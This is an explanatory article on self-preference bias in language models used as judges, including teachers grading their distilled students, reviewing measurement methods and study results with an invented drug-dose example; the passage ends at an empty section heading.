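# Self-preference bias when a language model judges its own outputs or those of its distilled student

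## What it means for a model to judge its own work or its student's

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Developers also use these models to grade text. They give the model a question, an answer and marking instructions, and treat its reply as a grade. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and a model used this way is called a judge. Human graders are slow and expensive, whereas a judge can mark thousands of answers and write out a reason for each mark. People use its verdicts to rank models on public benchmarks and, in training, to help decide which answers a model will learn to imitate.

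A model's judgment is harder to trust when it wrote the answer itself, or when the answer comes from a model that learned from it. Suppose an invented drug, orvexate, has a correct adult dose of 10 milligrams once a week. A large model, the teacher, wrongly gives the dose as 10 milligrams once a day. A developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the teacher's answers, and the student gives the daily dose too. Before release, the developer asks the teacher to review the student's work. The usefulness of that review depends on what the teacher has to do as judge, what the student learned from the teacher, and what the teacher can detect.

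### Three formats for a verdict

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) distinguish three evaluation formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, for example choosing between an answer that says to take orvexate daily and one that says weekly. In direct assessment, it scores a single answer, for example giving the student's paragraph on orvexate four out of five. In rubric-based evaluation, it marks each criterion yes or no, such as "Does the answer say how often to take the drug?"

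Judges in pairwise comparisons often favour whichever answer comes first (or, less often, second), so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. Direct assessment needs no second answer, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the developer changes the judge. Rubrics avoid both problems, but their results depend heavily on how each criterion is worded. If the criterion is "Does the answer give the correct dose?", the judge has to supply the dose itself, and a teacher that has the dose wrong will probably tick yes for the daily dose. The same teacher is likely to tick no if the criterion is "Does the answer say once a week?", because it only has to read the answer. But somebody has to know the dose to write that second criterion, and if the teacher drafts the rubric, its error ends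 up in the criterion.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry association of AI developers, describes it as a cheap way to move capabilities from a large, expensive teacher into a smaller student. The commonest version has three steps, which *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out formally:

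1. The developer collects a set of prompts, among them "What is the adult dose of orvexate?"
2. The teacher answers each prompt, and the developer stores every prompt with its answer.
3. The developer fine-tunes the student on these pairs, which means adjusting the parameters of an existing model so that the teacher's answers become more probable.

The quantity that the third step minimises is

loss = − Σ log P(next token of the teacher's answer | prompt, answer so far)

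where P is the probability that the student assigns and the sum runs over every token of every stored answer. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. On the orvexate prompt the loss falls as the student makes "once a day" more probable, exactly as it would fall for a correct dose. The teacher's turns of phrase, its habit of opening with a caveat and its way of laying out a list are made of tokens as well, and the student learns them by the same arithmetic. So a single procedure passes on both the manner and the mistakes, which is why the two are so easy to confuse afterwards.

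A developer can filter the stored answers before step three. If a person checks them against a reference book, the daily dose never reaches the student. If the teacher checks them, the developer is relying on the same review one stage earlier.

AI labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes. A lab that does this already has the teacher available as a grader. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, describes on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers during training and the teacher grades every token. Because this trains the student to produce what the teacher scores well, the same teacher's later approval of its answers adds little independent evidence of their quality.

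The article also describes teachers that are no larger than their students, including earlier versions of the same model. "Teacher" therefore refers to a role in training and doesn't imply greater knowledge. An unrelated judge can also be hard to find. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most current models are related to some degree, through distillation or similar training data, and they consider measuring that relatedness an open problem.

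### Preferring one's own text and recognising it

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than an equally good output by another author. The outputs must be equally good because a strong model that ranks its own answers above a weak model's may be right, as Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) noted about their own measure in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) deliberately use "self" in both terms to mean only that the same model wrote the text and is now reading it, without implying anything about whether the model has a notion of itself.

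Self-preference and self-recognition can each occur without the other. A judge that gives high marks to any text it finds predictable will favor its own text, which is predictable to it more or less by construction, even if it doesn't recognize the text as its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) argue for this account in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Compared with human raters, the judges they tested gave higher marks to low-perplexity text (text that a model finds unsurprising), whether or not the judge had written it. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4 marking summaries and proposes the wider name "familiarity bias". The explanation is not settled, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference more closely tied to self-recognition and to length than to perplexity.

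A judge can also recognize its own answer without preferring it. It might correctly identify which of two answers about orvexate it wrote, yet score the other higher because that one warns about kidney disease. "Which of these did you write?" and "Which of these is better?" are separate prompts, and the judge can pick a different answer for each.

Asking a model whether it wrote a text can also mislead, because a model that denies authorship may still be able to distinguish its own text from others' and may still overrate it. When Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4 one summary at a time and asked whether it was the author, it almost always said no, even for summaries it had written. Yet its confidence in that answer still gave some information about who the true author was, and it showed signs of favouring its own summaries.

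### The first observations, 2022–2023

These early findings come from models that developers have long since replaced. Their forerunner, *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, December 2022), examined automatic metrics that score a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. These metrics favoured systems built on the same underlying model, which is unsurprising because they measure how familiar a text is to that model.

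Zheng and colleagues raised the question for chatbots in mid-2023, borrowing the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 and an early Claude seemed to favour their own answers, but they also favoured some other models' answers, and GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. The team concluded that its data could not establish whether the bias existed. It also noted that testing for a stylistic preference is hard because it requires rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, a difficulty that has persisted in later research.

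Later that year, Koo and colleagues listed "egocentric bias" among six cognitive biases of judges, using comparisons that hid which model wrote each text. In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) found that metrics inflated the scores of news summaries written by their own underlying model, and did so most when they had no human-written summary for comparison. This is directly relevant to the orvexate case, because without a reference the judge has only its own parameters to rely on.

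### Why a teacher might catch its student's mistakes

The case for letting a teacher review its student rests on an old intuition, that checking is easier than producing. Filling in a sudoku takes search; checking a finished one takes a glance along each row, column and box. The generation-verification gap is the advantage a model has in checking answers over producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a formal definition that covers two different models as well as one. Let f be the model that writes, g the model that checks, and J(f) the average quality of what f writes. Use g's verdicts to filter the answers (or to give some more weight than others), and write J(f | g) for the average quality after filtering. Then

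gap(f, g) = J(f | g) − J(f)

An invented example shows how the gap behaves. The student answers the orvexate question ten times, three times correctly and seven times with the daily dose. A checker that keeps all three correct answers and two of the wrong ones raises the share of correct answers from 3/10 to 3/5, a gap of 0.3. A checker that approves everything leaves the share unchanged, so the gap is zero. A checker that wrongly accepts the daily dose as correct keeps the seven wrong answers and discards the three right ones, which lowers the share to zero, a gap of −0.3. If the student gives the daily dose all ten times, no filter can help, because there are no correct answers to keep.

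When f is the student and g is the teacher, we hope the gap is large. Song and colleagues found some support for this in their experiments, where the gap grew with the checker's capability and shrank with the writer's. This suggests that a large teacher would be well placed to check a small student. But they paired existing models of different sizes and did not train the writers on the checkers' answers, as distillation would. Even in sudoku, only the largest models they tested gained from checking their own solutions.

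*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between producing an answer and judging one. In computational problems, such as a sudoku, a checker can work through the steps. In aesthetic ones, a reader can admire prose it could not write. In factual ones, such as a dose, the contrast is between recalling an answer and picking it from a list. Song and colleagues expected checking to add almost nothing for facts, reasoning that a model has either learned a fact or hasn't, and they found almost no gap on trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues, however, found that a model learning new facts can confirm a correct answer before it can produce one, and that it keeps the ability to confirm longer than the ability to produce when training moves on to other material.

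The two results conflict less than they seem to. Song's team had models filter their own answers, while Davidson's team mainly gave them outside candidates, some correct and some plausibly wrong, as a user might. A model may well reject a wrong dose that somebody else made up but accept one it would have given itself, and the second case is what matters when a teacher reviews its student.

### A liked style and a shared mistake

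The teacher's review can fail in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

In the first case, the judge favors the student's style. Suppose the teacher has the weekly dose right, and the student and an unrelated model both give that dose with equal care. The teacher still scores the student higher because the answer reads like its own. This extension of self-preference to a related model is called preference leakage. It would make a ranking of the two models wrong, but no patient would take the wrong dose because of it. Rewriting the student's answer in a neutral style should reduce the advantage.

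In the second case, the judge shares the student's mistake. The teacher's parameters favour "once a day", the student writes "once a day", and the teacher finds nothing to correct. It would accept the daily dose from any author and in any wording, so hiding the student's name or paraphrasing its answer doesn't help. Adding outside information does, either by putting the prescribing sheet in the prompt or by using a judge that does not share the error. Review by the teacher is least suited to catching inherited mistakes like this one. The teacher might well have noticed if the student had miscopied its answer and written "100 milligrams", but it is likely to accept a faithful copy of its own error.

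Favouritism and poor judging can produce the same scores. If a teacher model prefers its student's incorrect daily dose to a correct answer from an unrelated model, it may be favouring its student, or it may have picked the daily dose no matter who wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to earlier measurements. They argue that when a judge votes for its own answer on a question it gets wrong, the vote may reflect poor judging rather than self-preference.

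A teacher that can answer a question correctly may still misjudge a student's answer to it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 approved wrong answers to elementary mathematics problems it could solve on its own, because the answers it was judging misled it. A similar error can occur when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as correct. If orvexate had once been a daily drug, a teacher retrained on the weekly dose could recommend that dose to every patient who asked and still approve a student's answer that gave the daily one.

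A reviewer therefore has to take the checks in order, since each depends on the ones before it.

1. Obtain a correct label for each of the student's answers, meaning a verdict that does not depend on the judge. For code this can be a unit test; for orvexate it is the prescribing sheet or a pharmacist.
2. Put the same questions to the judge without showing it the student's answers, and separate the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.
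3. Count how many of the student's wrong answers the judge accepts (its false acceptance rate), in each of the two groups.
4. Replace those wrong answers with an unrelated model's wrong answers to the same questions. If the judge accepts them just as readily, the problem lies in its competence, and a hunt for favouritism will find nothing.
5. Compare answers that the independent labels rate as equally good, and see whether the judge still marks its own or its student's higher.
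6. If it does, test whether the judge can recognise the text, and whether the preference fades when a rewrite keeps the content and removes the familiar style.

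## Measuring whether a judge overrates its own answers

A judge's raw win rate is the share of comparisons in which it picks its own answer over another model's. This rate alone doesn't show whether the judge is biased, because a fair judge will also pick its own answers more often if they are better.

### Deserved and undeserved votes

An independent label for each pair, saying which answer really is better, removes the ambiguity. Let accuracy be the share of questions on which the label puts the judge's own answer ahead of the opponent's. Deserved self-preference is how often the judge picks its own answer on those questions, and undeserved self-preference is how often it does so on the others. Roytburg and colleagues define bias as the raw win rate minus accuracy, which works out as

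Bias = (1 − accuracy) × undeserved self-preference − accuracy × (1 − deserved self-preference)

The first product measures the undeserved credit the judge gives itself, and the second measures its own good answers that it fails to recognise as such.

An invented judge, A, competes with one opponent on 100 questions and has the better answer on 70. It picks its own answer on 63 of those 70 (0.9) and on 18 of the other 30 (0.6). Its raw win rate is 81%, and its bias is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.11, so it awards itself 11 more wins than it earned. Two more invented judges show how little can be learned from the raw win rate, and how the bias figure can also be misleading.

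| Judge | Accuracy | Deserved | Undeserved | Raw win rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.045 |

Judge B looks unbiased only because its two kinds of error cancel out. It gives itself 12 wins it did not earn and misses 12 that it did earn. Judge C has less bias than A because its own answer is rarely the worse one, but when it is, C still picks it nine times in ten. A reviewer's job is to catch bad answers, so the most important figure is undeserved self-preference, which is how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. This figure mixes favouritism with the difficulty of judging hard questions, and a matched comparison can separate the two.

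### Questions with an answer key

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured undeserved self-preference on questions with checkable answers. They used 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks whose code they could run. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Earlier studies had often given different judges different opponents, so nobody could tell whether one judge was more biased than another or had merely faced weaker opponents.

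A judge voted for either answer or declared a tie by giving a single letter, with no reasoning. To measure judging accuracy and undeserved votes, the team kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They excluded pairs with two correct answers because a vote could reflect taste alone, and pairs with two wrong answers because there was no right verdict.

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three kinds of task. They also voted for themselves more often, and mostly with good reason. On the mathematics pairs, about 97% of the votes that the largest Qwen model cast for itself went to a correct answer. (That percentage is a share of the votes, whereas deserved self-preference in the formula above is a share of the questions.) The results for the Qwen2.5 judges, in per cent, show what happened as size increased:

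| Parameters | Judging accuracy, mathematics | Undeserved, mathematics | Undeserved, knowledge | Undeserved, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 54.1 | 57.5 | 53.7 | 46.6 |
| 7 billion | 82.7 | 56.9 | 63.6 | 47.7 |
| 14 billion | 73.8 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 53.6 |
| 32 billion | 90.6 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 50.2 |
| 72 billion | 92.4 | 86.2 | 73.5 | 62.7 |

The largest model is the best judge of mathematics, but it is also the most likely to favor its own answer when that answer is wrong, like the invented judge C. Anyone who picks a judge by its overall accuracy will miss this tendency.

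The evidence for a size trend is weaker than the table suggests. On mathematics, the four Llama judges show no steady rise with size, and their rates all fall between 29% and 40%. The 86.2% for the 72-billion-parameter model is an unweighted average over seven opponents. That model chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The five are weak models that must rarely have solved a problem the larger model failed, so each 100% probably comes from a handful of questions. On knowledge questions, the same judge chose its own wrong answer over GPT-4o's only 21% of the time.

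On mathematics, reasoning step by step before the verdict reduced undeserved self-preference in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 71% to 56%. The rate was 35% in a model of the same size and base that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. But that model judged its own answers rather than Qwen's, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference between the two models.

### Passing one's own failures

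A reviewer often sees only one answer and must pass or fail it. Pombal and colleagues tested judges in that position, using criteria that a program can check. Twelve models from five families wrote answers and then judged all the answers, including their own. One set of criteria came from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where each criterion was one hidden unit test and the judge had to predict whether the code would pass it by reading the code.

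Their measure starts from the false acceptance rate, β, the share of failed criteria that a judge marks as passed. It divides the judge's rate on its own outputs by its average rate on the outputs of unrelated models:

ratio = β(own outputs) / average β(unrelated models' outputs)

A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient with other models' answers as with its own. The denominator excludes models from the judge's own family, since the judge may favour them too. GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench was 20, the highest in the study, yet 97% of its verdicts there were correct. The rates used to calculate the ratios explain how both figures can be true.

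| Judge | Verdicts correct | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 115 of 578 (19.9%) | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 253 of 853 (29.7%) | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 396 of 1,042 (38.0%) | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 2,300 of 2,905 (79.2%) | 67.8% | 1.17 |
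| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 60 of 953 (6.3%) | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 writes good code, so only 337 of the roughly 70,000 verdicts in the benchmark were on its own failures. If it had misjudged all of them, its overall accuracy would have dropped by about a third of a percentage point.

GPT-5's ratio is so large because it passed only about 2% of the failures by unrelated models. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku both passed 38% of their own failures, but Haiku also passed 22% of those by other models, so its ratio is only 1.71. If GPT-5 had passed two more of every hundred failures by unrelated models, its ratio would have halved to about 10 with no change in how it treated its own code. Subtracting the rates gives a measure that is less sensitive to such small changes. The difference is 36 percentage points for GPT-5 and 16 for Haiku, so GPT-5's is more than twice as large, whereas its ratio is about twelve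 times as large.

Llama 4 Scout has a ratio close to 1, but it passes four-fifths of its own failures. It is far worse than GPT-5 at reviewing its own code, and it reviews other code hardly any better. Qwen 3 235B passes very few failures from any source, but only 65% of its verdicts are correct, so it must be rejecting a lot of working code. A low β alone doesn't make a judge useful, because a judge that rejected everything would have a β of zero.

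GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot, because a strong programmer's bugs are subtler. Pombal's team checked this by grouping the outputs by how often the twelve judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest, where it was zero. When they kept only the tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet had failed, GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to wrongly pass its own answer as Sonnet's. Difficulty therefore explains only part of GPT-5's ratio of 20.

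The two related models were also lenient toward each other. GPT-5 passed failures by gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, at 12 times its rate for unrelated models. In turn, gpt-oss-120B passed GPT-5's failures at 9 times its rate for unrelated models, compared with 6 times for its own failures. A preference for its own text cannot explain why gpt-oss-120B was more lenient with GPT-5 than with itself, so the subtlety of GPT-5's bugs probably contributed here too.

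On IFEval the effect was much weaker. Ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the twelve were clearly different from 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but it was based on 7 false passes out of 32 failures, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53. Gemma 3 4B passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own.

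More reasoning didn't help on IFEval either, unlike in Chen and colleagues' study. Setting Claude Sonnet to reason at low, medium or high effort instead of its default raised its ratio from about 1 to about 1.6, even though its verdicts also became more accurate. The results may differ because the two studies used different formats and tasks.

### Medical answers without a key

Pombal and colleagues also ran the twelve judges on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by people. A program can't check many of these criteria, such as those on tone, so the team used the majority vote of five of the judges as the reference.

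Here five judges had ratios below 1, four of them with intervals entirely below 1. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest ratio, 0.71: it passed 17% of its own failures and 24% of those by unrelated models. GPT-5 again had the highest, 1.54, with rates of 8.3% and 5.4%. Small gaps like this add up over thousands of criteria. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself almost 5 points above the reference on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 above. Either difference could change the order of a close ranking. Self-preference was stronger on some topics, such as when to send a patient to emergency care.

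### Picking between equally good answers

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of equally good answers, rather than finding out which answer is better. In such a pair, a fair judge would have no reason to choose its own answer. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Twenty models each answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead.
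2. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers whose average scores differ by 0.25 or less count as equally good.
3. Each of the twenty then judges its own answer against an equally good one, twice, with the order swapped. A vote for itself counts only if it picks its own answer both times.
4. The same judge compares pairs of equally good answers by other models. The team names one answer in each pair as the target and records how often the judge picks it both times.

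The bias is the rate in step three minus the rate in step four. A judge scores nothing in either step when its choice changes with the order of the answers, so the neutral rate is not one half and the subtraction is necessary. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23. In all, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero.

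One of the three, Llama 3.2 3B, reached that result without judging fairly. It picked its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of pairs and the target in both orders in 0.7%, which suggests that its choice almost always followed the position. To catch such cases, Yang and colleagues also gave every judge pairs of answers that clearly differed in quality, and treated any judge that got fewer than 80% right as unfit to judge.

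The weak point is the claim that the answers are equally good. The two scoring models' scores differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin that defines a tie. Three human experts who sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality agreed with the automatic method on 80% of pairs, though the team had deliberately chosen close cases. The baseline also can't completely cancel out general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang's team holds that it does. The target is an arbitrary member of its pair, so the baseline mostly measures how consistent the judge is. If a judge prefers long answers and also writes them, that preference will still show up as self-preference.

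Both 2026 studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its self-preference varied with the task. It was more likely to pass failed code when the code was its own than when it came from an unrelated model. It showed no clear preference on the medical criteria, and on everyday requests it preferred other models' answers. A single bias score would hide these differences, so a tester needs to measure bias on the kind of work the judge will review.

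### Machine-written and human-written résumés

A judge's own answers can also be compared with human writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI was widely used. They had several models write their own version of each résumé, then asked the models to choose between versions. After controlling for content quality, they found that the major models had a bias of 67% to 82% against the human-written résumés, on a scale built from standard fairness metrics.

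In comparisons between models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés over those of Llama 3.3 70B by 69% and over those of GPT-4o by 28%, while GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own. GPT-4o was among the most biased against human writing, so it may prefer machine-written prose in general rather than its own in particular. A test that compares a judge's text only with human text cannot distinguish these two preferences, so it needs a third version by an unrelated model.

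Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting. How much of it is unfair depends on how well the study controlled for résumé quality, since a candidate whose rewrite makes the same experience easier to follow deserves some advantage.

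### The choices a tester faces

The tester should first choose a format that matches the decision the test will inform. Pombal and colleagues compared formats on IFEval with the nine open-weight models and found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they scored one answer or checked criteria. They suspect that a judge recognises its own answer more easily beside another model's. If the teacher in the orvexate example will pass or fail the student's answers one at a time, the test should also present them one at a time and count false acceptances. A pairwise test may exaggerate the teacher's favouritism in such a review. It may also understate the risk, because the second answer could say "once a week" and give the teacher a hint it won't have when it sees the student's answer alone.

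Pairwise tests normally show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, but studies differ in how they score verdicts that change with the order. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, Chen and colleagues would record a tie, while Yang and colleagues would record that the judge did not choose itself. If a judge picks its own answer in one order and declares a tie in the other, Chen's rule counts a win for the judge's own answer, but Yang's judges could not declare ties. Self-preference rates from the two studies are therefore not comparable, and any baseline has to use the same scoring rule as the rate it corrects.

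The source of the correct labels matters most. Programs and answer keys check only what somebody thought to check. For example, a mathematics answer key does not cover the working, and a unit test covers only the inputs its author chose. People can label almost anything, but their labels are expensive. For the 2,000 answers in their study, Yang and colleagues put the cost of human labels at $5,000 to $7,500, compared with $78 for their two scoring models.

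A panel of models can label answers cheaply, but it should exclude the judge under test and that judge's relatives. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues recalculated each ratio after removing the judge's family from the reference vote. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26, so the original panel had hidden some of the bias. Removing relatives doesn't guarantee independent labels. On the criteria that every model had failed, the largest judges from the five families still agreed more than chance would predict about which failures to mark as passes. If a whole panel had wrongly learned that orvexate is a daily drug, it would label the student's answer correct, and the teacher's mistaken approval would count as an accurate verdict.

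## Telling self-preference from poor judgement on hard questions

Where there is an answer key, a judge's undeserved votes for itself all fall on questions it got wrong, and it may well judge those questions badly whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student in an exam, who will often choose the wrong option on a multiple-choice question they couldn't answer unaided, without showing any favouritism.

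A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one may favour its own text, accept that mistake whoever wrote it, or be guessing. Collecting more such verdicts won't show which explanation is correct.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Roytburg's team settles it with a matched comparison, which keeps the question and the correct answer but replaces the judge's wrong answer.

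1. Find a question that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own. The team does this twice, with the order swapped, and averages the two.
3. Find other models that also got the question wrong. Put each of their answers in place of the judge's, against the same correct answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for it. If there are several, take the average.
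4. Subtract the probability in step three from the one in step two.
5. Repeat for every such question and run a paired t-test on the differences.

In symbols, for a question x,

d(x) = P(vote for own wrong answer) − average P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

t = mean of d / (standard deviation of d / √N)

where N is the number of differences. A question that would trick the judge with anybody's wrong answer raises both probabilities, so it cancels out in the subtraction. A large positive t means that the judge favours its own wrong answers by more than chance would explain.

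For example, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave its own answer 62.0% of the vote, averaged over 50 wrong answers. It gave other models' wrong answers 42.7%, a difference of 19.3 percentage points. So about two-thirds of the apparent self-preference would have appeared even if the model had not been judging its own text.

The gap also depends on the opponent. Against correct answers by a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the same judge gave its own wrong answers 99.6% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 87.4%. Because the second rate was already so high, favouritism could have added at most 12.6 points. Against GPT-4o, the two rates were 30.9% and 19.2%, so favouritism could have produced a much larger gap.

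### Where the preference remains

The team reran four earlier studies with this control, including Chen and colleagues' study and Panickssery and colleagues' news-summary experiment. The reruns covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared. Of 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 still showed a preference significantly above zero at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance alone.

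The averages below weight every judge equally. The first percentage column shows the vote for the judge's own wrong or inferior answer, and the next shows what remains after subtraction, in percentage points.

| Task | Vote for own, % | Remaining difference | Judges still significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 39.4 | 2.0 | 2 of 11 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 49.1 | 6.9 | 7 of 11 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 32.7 | 4.4 | 7 of 11 |
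| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 35.0 | 11.0 | 3 of 3 |
| German–English translation | 32.2 | 4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 32.9 | −2.5 | 1 of 3 |
| News summaries (two datasets) | 48.3 | −20.7 | 0 of 4 |

The ninth dataset was AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. On it, the three smallest Qwen judges ended just below zero, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter judges still had 9 and 12 points.

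The headline reduction of 90% overstates how consistently the effect disappears across judges. It is close to a plain average of the judges' relative changes, in which a judge whose preference reverses counts as a reduction of more than 100%. On mathematics, this method gives a reduction of 99%, and seven of the eleven judges end up at or below zero, but the largest Qwen judge still has a preference of 20.0 points and the next largest 12.4.

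Larger judges tend to keep more of their preference after the control. On MMLU, the remaining difference for the Qwen models rises with every step in size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. For the Llama models, it rises from −12.6 at 3 billion to 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, the highest on that dataset. Chen's finding that large Qwen judges favour their own wrong answers on knowledge questions therefore still holds, though the effect is much smaller.

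Significance depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the effect, so a significant result can have a smaller effect than one that isn't significant. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a difference of 9.4 points on mathematics, with 29 wrong answers, and just missed significance at the 5% level. Llama 3.1 8B had a difference of only 1.0 point on code, but with 107 wrong answers it was significant at that level.

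The results for news summaries are unusual. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 47.2% of the vote and other models' inferior summaries 70.0%. GPT-3.5 behaved similarly. The other models' summaries, which served as substitutes for the judge's own, only had to be worse than the opponent's, so they could still be much better than the judge's. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which may have written better summaries. The votes therefore do not show that the judges dislike their own writing, but they do not support favouritism either.

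### The same mistake from another author

Replacing the wrong answer with one from another model can change the mistake as well as the author. Suppose the judge outputs "10 milligrams once a day" and the other model outputs "100 milligrams once a week". Both are wrong, but only the first matches what the judge has learned. The judge would probably prefer the daily dose even if the two models had swapped answers, so a positive difference would come from an error in what it has learned rather than from self-preference.

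As a check, Roytburg's team kept only the substitutes that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. Averaged over mathematics, knowledge and code, three judges still favoured their own version: Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5 points, and the 32-billion- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models by 11.8 and 7.9. The other eight judges averaged zero or below.

This is probably the most informative result in the study for a reviewer, because it compares answers that make the same mistake. Most of the judges showed no remaining favouritism in that comparison, but something in the three large judges' own wording or reasoning still drew extra votes from them. That could be a familiar style, but large models also write persuasive explanations, and this test can't separate the two.

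The size of the remaining effect is uncertain. When the team used every available substitute in the same analysis, the figure for Llama 3.3 fell to 4.4 points, a third of its value with matched mistakes, while the largest Qwen judge's rose from 7.9 to 12.8. The team describes the two sets of results as consistent, which is accurate for the direction of the large effects but overstates the agreement on their size.

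### How firmly the judge votes

If poor judgement explains most of these votes, judges should be less certain on questions they got wrong. Roytburg's team tested this with Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability is spread. For a vote between two answers it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a vote for one of them. Entropy is 1 bit when the judge splits its vote evenly, 0.47 bits when it splits it 90 to 10, and zero when it is certain.

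In 41 of 56 experiments, the judge's votes had higher entropy on questions it had failed, by about 0.1 bits on average over all 56. On those failed questions, judges with higher entropy in their votes on their own answers also tended to have higher entropy in their votes on other models' answers, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. The team takes this as further evidence that uncertainty rather than narcissism drives the votes.

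The first finding fits that account, but the second supports it less than it appears to, because entropy doesn't show which answer a vote favours. A judge that gave its own wrong answers 90% of the vote and everyone else's 10% would be extremely partial, yet its entropy would be 0.47 bits in both cases. Subtracting the votes can detect this bias when comparing entropies can't. The rise in entropy on failed questions also correlated only weakly (0.25) with undeserved self-preference.

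### Labels, sample sizes and substitutes

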